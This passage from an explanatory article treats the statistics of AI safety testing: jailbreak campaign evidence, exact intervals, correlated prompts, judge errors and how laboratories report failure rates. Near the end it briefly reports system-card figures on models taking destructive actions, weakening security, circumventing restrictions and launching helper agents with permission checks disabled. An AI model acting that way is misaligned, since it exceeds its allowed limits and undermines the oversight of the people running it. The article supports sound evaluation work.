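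The same method works for attack campaigns. Suppose a campaign would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and an acceptable one 10% of the time. An unsuccessful campaign is nine times as likely against the acceptable model. About 4,400 prompts without a failure would provide equally strong evidence that a model's failure rate is 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the campaign would break the acceptable model 85% of the time, an unsuccessful one is only 1.5 times as likely against that model. Even five unsuccessful campaigns of this kind provide less evidence than one of the first kind.

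A high attack success rate is therefore not enough to make a test informative. Kaur's percentages are illustrative, and real ones are hard to get. Testers need to run a campaign on an unsafe model to find out how often it breaks one. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build suitable models but almost never report the result of such a test.

### Assumed rates and related prompts

The failure rates in these calculations are assumptions. Kaur based them on published estimates that she calls "defensible rather than authoritative", and used the same rates for every test suite. A developer who wants to rule out a rate of 1% needs 299 clean prompts, whatever the model's true rate is. But whether 1% is the right rate to rule out depends on how serious the harm is and how many people will use the model.

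The choice of the lower rate also matters. If the alternative to 1% is 0.1% instead of 0.5%, a clean result from 520 prompts multiplies the odds of the higher rate by 0.009 instead of 0.073. If the alternative to 0.1% is 0.01% instead of 0.05%, one failure multiplies them by 6.3 instead of 1.5. Kaur's comparison of the two kinds of evidence therefore applies to claims of a 50% improvement and would change for larger ones.

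The assumption of independent trials is more likely to mislead a tester, because it makes clean results look more convincing than they are. Suppose the 299 prompts are 13 families of 23 related prompts, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. If the families' failure rates follow a beta distribution with a mean of 1%, the chance of a clean result is about 22%, rather than the 5% that independent trials would give.

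Replacing 299 with the effective sample size doesn't give the right answer either. The design effect is 3.2, so the sample is equivalent to about 93 independent prompts, which would show no failures 39% of the time. Kaur warns that this substitution is only a rough guide, and recommends reporting the exact interval calculated from the actual counts, along with a second interval that models the correlation. The second interval also depends on an assumption about how failure rates vary across families. If about 9% of families fail on 11% of their prompts and the others never fail, the mean and correlation are the same, but the chance of seeing no failures is 31%.

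The upper limit also covers only outputs that the judge flags. The judge used by Maple and colleagues missed 16.4% of violating responses. At that miss rate, the 0.57% limit after 520 clean prompts becomes 0.69% for responses that are actually harmful.

### Above, below or undecided

There is a precedent in mining for accepting that a sample can't always show which side of a cut-off a unit is on. Krige calculated that, with 50 samples per block and a cut-off of 3 pennyweights per ton, engineers couldn't safely class blocks valued between 2.17 and 4.01 pennyweights as ore or waste. That range runs from 28% below the cut-off to 34% above it.

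A tester could give the same three verdicts for failure rates. A category is "above" if the one-sided 95% lower limit on its rate is higher than the cut-off, "below" if the upper limit is lower than the cut-off, and "undecided" otherwise. A category whose true rate is at the cut-off then has at most a 5% chance of being called "above" and at most a 5% chance of being called "below".

With a 1% cut-off and 50 prompts, three or more failures put a category above the cut-off. Fewer failures, even none, leave it undecided. With 1,000 prompts, four or fewer failures put it below, 16 or more put it above, and five to 15 leave it undecided. This undecided range, which covers measured rates from 0.5% to 1.5%, is wider relative to the cut-off than Krige's.

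In the earlier example, 90 of the 100 harm categories have a true rate of 0.5% and the other ten have a true rate of 3%. With 50 prompts per category, about two categories will be classed as above the 1% cut-off and 98 as undecided. Almost all of those classed as above the cut-off will have a true rate of 3%. This result is less dramatic than a report of 28 bad categories, but it fairly describes what the test found. With 1,000 prompts per category, about 40 will be classed as below the cut-off, ten as above it and 50 as undecided.

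The exact interval doesn't remove the bias from selecting categories with high measured rates. In the 50-prompt test, the two-sided 95% intervals miss the true rate in about 0.35% of all categories, but in 17% of those with three or more failures. This is because every miss comes from a category that had unusually many failures for its true rate. A tester who reports intervals for only the worst categories should also say how many categories there were.

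An undecided result might tempt a tester to keep testing until the verdict changes. Suppose a model fails 1% of the time and the tester runs batches of 299 prompts until one comes out clean. Each batch has a 5% chance of being clean, so the chance of getting at least one clean batch in ten is 40%. The tester can avoid this problem by deciding in advance how many times to check the results and dividing the 5% risk among those checks. If two checks split the risk equally, a clean result needs at least 368 prompts instead of 299 to rule out a 1% failure rate.

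### When somebody has to decide

A developer must eventually release a model or hold it back, just as a mine operator must dig a block or leave it. When the verdict is undecided, the developer still needs a rule for choosing, and that rule determines which errors are more common. The table shows how often a category passes a 1% limit with 1,000 prompts under three rules.

| True failure rate | Undecided categories fail (at most 4 failures) | Measured rate at most 1% (at most 10 failures) | Undecided categories pass (at most 15 failures) |
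|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 44.0% | 98.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 58.3% | 95.2% |
| 2% | Under 0.01% | 1.0% | 15.4% |
| 3% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | 0.2% |

The strictest rule almost never passes a category with a 2% failure rate, but it rejects more than half of those with a 0.5% rate. If the two kinds of category are equally common, that rule is worthwhile only if passing a bad category does over 50 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. The most lenient rule is better than the ordinary pass mark only if rejecting a good category does at least about 11 times as much harm as passing a bad one. Between these extremes, comparing the measured rate with the limit works well here, because 1,000 prompts are enough to separate 0.5% from 2%.

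Kaur also bases the amount of evidence a developer needs on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose releasing an unsafe model is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one, and the model initially has an even chance of being unsafe. The developer should release it only if the test reduces the odds that it is unsafe by a factor of at least 100. If a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, this takes 915 prompts without a failure when the unsafe model's failure rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1% and 92,097 when it is 0.01%.

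For the rarest harms, no realistic number of prompts can settle which of two possible failure rates is right. If a developer can run at most 100,000 independent trials, finding no failures can't halve the odds of the higher rate when that rate is below about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that developers should then stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. She doesn't claim that any particular harm is this rare, and acknowledges that more efficient adaptive attacks could change the threshold.

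A report should therefore give the verdict and the decision separately. If the verdict is undecided and the model is released anyway, writing only "passed" would hide the uncertainty from readers.

### How organizations report results now

AILuminate's grades let readers compare systems quickly but don't show how close a system is to a grade boundary. On the results page, MLCommons warns that its tests "only have negative predictive power". A system with a good grade may still be unsafe, because the grade means only that the test has not found critical weaknesses.

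A system that gives one response to each of the official test's 12,000 prompts can have at most 11 violations and still be under the 0.1% cut-off for an Excellent grade. But with 11 violations, the one-sided 95% upper limit on its true violation rate is 0.15%, and the limit falls below 0.1% only with six or fewer. In a single category of 1,000 prompts, even a system with no violations has an upper limit of 0.3%, so an Excellent grade for one category can't show that the true rate is under 0.1%.

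The other grades depend on a reference system, so their meaning changes with that system's performance. On the results page for MLCommons' *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, the boundaries between grades are at violation rates of 0.1%, 7.7%, 23.1% and 46.3%, which implies that the reference system's rate was about 15.4%. A system graded Good could have given violating responses more than a fifth of the time. None of the 39 systems was graded Excellent, and 35 got a lower grade under attack than on the unmodified prompts.

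Judge errors probably add more uncertainty to AILuminate's grades than the sampling of prompts does, and the resulting error band can cover more than one grade. Adding an exact interval to each grade would help, but the interval would not account for judge errors.

System cards from late 2026 mix percentages, intervals and verbal descriptions. OpenAI gives 95% intervals for GPT-6 Astra's results on fixed jailbreak prompts, but only percentages for harmful actions in simulated workplaces. The rates for destructive actions, weakened security and circumvented restrictions are all 0.0%. If each figure came from 500 independent tasks with no failures, the upper confidence limit would be 0.6%. The rate of service disruptions rose from 0.0% to 0.3% when the model had added instructions about asking for approval, but a few chance failures could explain a change that small.

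GPT-6 Astra didn't try to attack two decoy services planted in a set of difficult hacking problems, but OpenAI says this doesn't show that the model would respect every boundary in real use. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added more generally that a lack of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings. This warning is about whether results carry over to new situations, which a larger sample of the same problems can't show.

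OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The gap is so large that a modest sample would establish it. But the number of requests would matter if someone compared the 8.5% failure rate with a 10% limit. If the rate came from 17 failures in 200 independent requests, the two-sided 95% interval would be 5.0% to 13.3%, so the true rate could plausibly be above or below the limit. If it came from 170 failures in 2,000, the interval would be 7.3% to 9.8%, which is entirely below the limit.

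Anthropic summarizes Claude Opus 5's results on single harmful requests as "high harmless response rates". In its summary for Claude Mythos 5.1, it says the model refused malicious requests to coding and computer-use agents at rates comparable to those of recent Claude models. These descriptions are useful in a summary, but readers need the counts to know how much the "comparable" rates could differ.

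Showing that a failure is very rare takes an especially large sample. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card, says that Mythos 5.1 launched helper agents with disabled permission checks less than 0.01% of the time. A tester who saw this only once would need about 47,400 independent trials in total to bring the one-sided 95% upper limit on the rate down to 0.01%.

Official guidance is moving towards clearer statements of uncertainty. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, introduces guidance on statistical models for AI evaluations. It warns that common methods of analysis can rely on unstated assumptions, confuse different notions of performance or fail to measure uncertainty accurately. NIST's own results tables also include uncertainty. An example entry for a genetics test in *AITE Test Results* gives an average error rate of 0.5606, with a 95% interval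 from 0.5492 to 0.5721.

Under China's 10% limit on unsafe output, a model tested on 1,000 questions can pass with 100 failures. The one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate would be below 10% only if it had about 84 failures or fewer.

### What to report

Kaur proposes a template with 22 fields for each harm category. She says a laboratory already has the necessary data when it finishes a test, but some fields, such as the success rate of an attack against a model known to be unsafe, would take extra work. A shorter list covers what readers need to interpret a rate and compare it with a cut-off. It includes the choice of prompts and the judge because, as Chouldechova and colleagues argue, two success rates are comparable only if they measure compatible things.

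The example is an imaginary test of requests for help with fraud, one of the 100 harm categories, with a cut-off of 1%.

| What to report | Example |
|---|---|
| Failures (*k*) | 1 |
| Trials (*n*) | 50 |
| Unit | One response to one prompt |
| Draws per prompt | 1 |
| Prompt selection | Random sample from 5,000 written requests, with no jailbreaks and no shared templates |
| Judge threshold | A score of at least 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1 |
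| Stopping rule | Fixed at 50 prompts before testing |
| Categories tested | 100, with results for all of them published; 28 had at least one failure |
| Interval | 0.05% to 10.6% (exact, 95%, two-sided) |
| Probability of exceeding the cut-off | 16% if a tenth of categories have a rate of 3% and the rest 0.5%; 46% if the rates follow a beta distribution with the same mean and variance |

This sample can't show whether the category is bad. The two probabilities are far apart because 50 prompts per category are too few to show which mix of true rates is right. But if missing a bad category is ten times worse than investigating a good one, either probability is high enough to justify an investigation.
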